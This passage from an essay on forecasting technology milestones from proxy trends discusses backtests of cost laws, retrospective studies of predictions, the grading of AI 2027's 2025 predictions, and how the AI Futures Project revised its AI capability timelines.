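Multiplying each weight by its probability and adding the results gives 40%. Dropping the last row and scaling up the other weights to total 100% would give 46%. For the last row, the forecaster has to estimate the probability without using any of the proxies, perhaps from base rates, as Davidson did. A reader who simply counted dates might put the chance above 80%, because five of the six November dates fall in 2027.

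Forecasters have drawn different conclusions from METR's report. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the report, while Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read it and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", though this wasn't always clear to readers. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that their supporting documents had implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the team had in practice assumed none. The condition matters more now that people in the industry are arguing for a slowdown. KSL reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for one in September, and the AI Futures Project itself wants companies to pause.

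The 40% forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. If there is a 25% chance of such a slowdown, and a SAR would then have only an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, the unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 8%, or 32%. The forecaster should publish both the 40% and the 32%, and define "substantial" in advance. Otherwise, if companies paused for three months and a SAR arrived in March 2028, nobody could say whether the conditional forecast had failed or its condition had not been met.

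## Checking proxy forecasts against outcomes and revising them

It helps to check separately whether the proxy followed its trend and whether the milestone arrived when the proxy reached the threshold. Suppose that batteries reach 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram in 2055, as the airline's forecaster expected, but no airliner crosses the Atlantic on battery power until 2070. The forecaster was right about the trend but should correct the assumed link between the proxy and the milestone. If batteries instead reach that level in 2070 and the flight takes place the same year, the forecast date is still 15 years too early, but the link held and the forecaster should correct the trend.

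### Did the proxy follow its trend?

Many technologies have cost records going back decades, so researchers can test trends thoroughly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law, which predicts it from time, was close behind. Production had mostly grown exponentially, so the result gives little guidance on a technology whose production is about to level off. The sample probably also overrepresents successes, since few people keep decades of cost records for a product that failed.

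Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared these formulas with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, produced forecasts from the two laws using only earlier data, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts', and the models' medians were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests.

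Solar power shows how large such errors can be. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that climate economists use. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year leaves 77% of the original cost, while a fall of 15% a year leaves 20%. Extending the long-run trend in panel prices, a fall of about 10% a year, would have left 35%, still too high but much closer.

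Battery price forecasts have erred in the other direction. In December 2020, the research company BloombergNEF expected the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack to fall from $137 per kilowatt-hour that year to $101 in 2023. Prices rose in 2022 as lithium and other materials became more expensive, and its 2023 survey gave an average of $139. Three years was too short for the long-term decline in prices to offset the 2022 increase.

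### Did the milestone arrive when expected?

There is much less evidence on the link between a proxy and its milestone. Most retrospective studies check whether dated predictions came true but don't separate forecasts that used a proxy and a threshold from those that relied on judgement.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the twentieth century in a list published in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of all the predictions to be both good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright linked the difference to long, steady improvements in the cost and performance of computing. This is encouraging for forecasters who rely on such trends, but Kahn and Wiener had not calculated when a trend would reach a threshold.

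Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, asked experts to assess predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Overall accuracy was quite high, and again higher for information technology than for technologies with mainly physical effects. Both studies judged predictions against a deadline, which shows whether something happened in time but not how many years off the forecast was.

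Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) come closer to testing proxies in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They compared forecasting methods and found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This supports using measured trends to estimate a date once an expert has judged whether the event will happen. But many of the quantitative forecasts simply extended a trend, so the result doesn't show how often a threshold chosen for an unprecedented event turns out to be right.

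*A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet with a Mass Similar to Earth* (Arbesman and Laughlin, 2010) scored known planets by mass and estimated temperature, projected how the scores would improve, and gave early May 2011 as the most likely date for the announcement. Within weeks of the paper's publication, astronomers announced a candidate called Gliese 581g, but later analyses found no convincing sign that it existed. In 2014, astronomers announced Kepler-186f, an Earth-sized planet at a suitable distance from its star, but could not measure its mass. Proxima Centauri b, with a minimum mass slightly above Earth's, followed in 2016. The forecast was about three or five years early, depending on whether size is an acceptable substitute for mass. It did far better than Moravec's date for human-level AI, perhaps because its score measured the properties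 that defined the milestone.

Nobody can estimate a general success rate from a few cases like these. People also remember striking hits and failures better than forecasts that missed by a few years.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to start checking them within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. A pace of 1x means a quantity is on schedule, and 0.5x means it is advancing half as fast as predicted.

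| Quantity | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| 80% time horizon | The curve for a scenario-speed forecast | 1.04x the intended curve, 0.66x the one published by mistake |
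| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, though perhaps not for the largest training run |

*Results from Lifland and Kokotajlo.*

The coding score rose by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. The valuation reached the predicted level about six months after the scenario's publication instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. Respondents to a separate survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated coding progress, expecting a score of 88% by the end of the year when the best was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. These errors went in opposite directions, which is a reason to doubt that either measure could stand in for the other.

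Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They preferred the category figures because they didn't want computing power to count for almost half the result.

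Dividing the time the scenario allowed by the pace gives a new duration, which can be counted from the publication date. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and had AI begin to take over its own development around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, this would take 32 months and happen in late 2027. At 58% it would happen in April 2028, and at 84% in May 2027, so the choice of average moves the date by almost a year. The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this gave them a date of mid-2028.

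The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected quantities only indirectly related to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's effect on the speed of software research, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. But that figure is an estimate too, and it was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. For time horizons, the published graph contained an error. The score against the published curve shows how readers would have fared if they had relied on it, while the score against the intended curve tests the model behind it.

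In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace from 65% to 70–90%. New data contributed, but the group had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had missed badly. Dropping them makes sense when estimating the current pace, but it means that the rise doesn't measure how much AI progress had sped up. The biggest miss was a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI, which had shown no progress. The group also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

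The authors graded their own forecast, but they published the individual results in a spreadsheet so others could check them. Even a perfect grade for 2025 would support only the trends, because the scenario's main milestones were not due until 2027.

### A procedure for revising a date

A forecaster should decide how to respond to new data before seeing it. The airline's forecaster expects the best battery to store about 315 watt-hours per kilogram in 2030, and can work out now what a higher or lower figure would mean for the forecast.

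| Best battery in 2030 | Date if the doubling time stays at 15 years | Date if the doubling time is recalculated from 2010 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2060 | 2070 |
| 315 | 2055 | 2055 |
| 400 | 2050 | 2046 |

*Arithmetic from the invented battery figures.*

A disappointing reading of 250 moves the forecast date of the flight back by five years under one rule and by 15 under the other, which is the rule Farmer and Lafond's method uses. A forecaster who waits until 2030 to choose a rule may choose the one that keeps the date close to what he already believes.

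Successive forecasts should use the same milestone and the same statistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion was already 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. His median was later because he saw some chance of a much longer wait. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian and several other newspapers later compared that most likely year with the group's new medians, or with the output of its new model. This exaggerated how much the forecast had changed. If a milestone's definition has to change, the forecaster can publish dates for both the old and new versions at least once, so that readers can connect the two series.

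When both the data and the method have changed, it is best to run the old method on the new data first, so that any shift in the forecast date comes from the data alone. The forecaster can then change the threshold, the growth rate or the model one at a time, and log the reason for each change and the resulting date.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) what would change his forecast. He would move the date earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. If reliable data on coding uplift appeared, he would refit the model to them and might rebuild it around uplift. He didn't say how far any of these would move the date, but the list makes his later changes easier to trust. The group added uplift to its model eight months later, following a plan made before anyone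 knew what date the new proxy would give.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The group has forecast several milestones that are easy to confuse. *AI 2027* emphasised the superhuman coder, an AI with the output of a company that had 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. The group later switched to the less demanding Automated Coder. It also forecasts dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher and for a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would match the best experts at virtually all intellectual work.

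| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 / 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 / 2033 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 2030 / mid-2032 | 2031 / – | December 2030 / January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 / mid-2030 | – | About 18 months earlier for both |
| August 2026 | November 2027 / January 2030 | End of 2028 / about 2030 | – |
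| November 2026 | – | 2027 / 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all authors |

*Medians for Kokotajlo / Lifland, except where stated. A dash means that no comparable figure is given here. The group's April post put the earlier Automated Coder medians slightly sooner, at late 2029 and early 2032.*

The forecasts moved later in 2025 mostly because of a new model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. The group traced about two of those five years to a smaller boost from AI before it can fully automate coding. The old model had ignored that discoveries get harder to make, and it also contained a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did including the computation that experiments need. Revised inputs added the last year, of which about 0.6 years came from time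 horizons growing more slowly than expected. New measurements of AI therefore explain roughly an eighth of the change.

Evidence played a much larger part in the April 2026 revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added newly tested AIs and METR's enlarged task set, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

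A simplified calculation shows how much each change mattered. If the 80% horizon was one hour at the time, reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The faster rate cuts this to 50 months, and the lower threshold then cuts it to 44. The doubling time therefore accounts for 19 months of the 25-month reduction and the threshold for six. If we lower the threshold first, the threshold accounts for nine months and the doubling time for 16. The log should record the order because it affects these shares. The group's full model moved Kokotajlo's date by about a year and a half.

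The lower threshold is harder to defend than the faster doubling time. Opus 4.6's long time horizon had already moved Kokotajlo's date, and he then moved it again by lowering the horizon he thought necessary. The second change is legitimate if he learned that an AI with a given horizon was more useful than he had thought. But if he lowered the threshold because the AI could do longer tasks, he counted the same evidence twice.

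The August revision had several causes. The group added uplift and revenue as proxies and made its forecasts conditional on the fastest feasible progress. It also fixed an approximation that would have made the dates too early because it ignored how much AI was already speeding up research. Kokotajlo's median still moved about seven months earlier, and Lifland's about six. The reported medians alone don't show how much each change contributed.

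November's revision came mainly from METR's new study of Anthropic, though the group also used several new extrapolations to interpret the data. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by an amount that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Three months earlier, they had judged reality to be behind the scenario. The two comparisons use different quantities, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much a judgment of the scenario depends on what the grader measures. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team had some internal disagreements and uncertainty about the new measurement.

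### Responsiveness or overconfidence

Frequent revisions aren't a fault in themselves, since a forecaster who never moves is ignoring the evidence. But there is a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster should move on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derive it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p and later learns whether it happened, then

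expected total of squared changes = p × (1 − p).

For a forecast that starts at 20%, the limit is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 50% and back has made two changes of 0.3, whose squares add up to 0.18, and is no closer to knowing the answer. This may be bad luck if it happens once, but a forecaster who does it regularly is overreacting to news or started out too sure.

This test needs repeated probabilities for one fixed event, which the medians in the table don't provide. A rougher check is whether each new median falls well within the previous range. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. His next two medians, mid-2030 and January 2030, were well within that range, so those revisions fit the uncertainty he had stated.

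The November revision fits less well. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher would normally come after an Automated Coder, so his new median of 2027 for the researcher implies that he now expected both by then. Within three months, his central estimate had moved close to the early end of his old range. Under Kokotajlo's model, the speed-up implied by METR's study had less than a 4% chance. A calibrated forecaster will see a 4% surprise in about one of every 25 forecasts, and the group tracks many quantities, but this quantity was one of the most important.

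The direction of past revisions is also informative, because a forecaster who can predict his next revision should make it now. Lifland's recorded medians for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16, which is a mild sign that he was adjusting too slowly. FutureSearch notes that the *AI 2027* forecasters then drifted towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026. This reversal happened because a corrected model pushed the dates one way and new data soon pushed them the other, so it doesn't look like slow adjustment. It suggests that the uncertainty about the model was larger than the movement of any one median showed.

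In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi criticizes the November change because he thinks many people were belatedly correcting a failure to update. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Forecasters had good reason to discount that figure because Anthropic was describing its own progress. But they could have decided in August how much they would revise their forecasts if the company reported 1.5x, and how much more if outsiders confirmed it. If they had published both numbers, readers could have told how much of November's change came from METR's evidence and how much was overdue.
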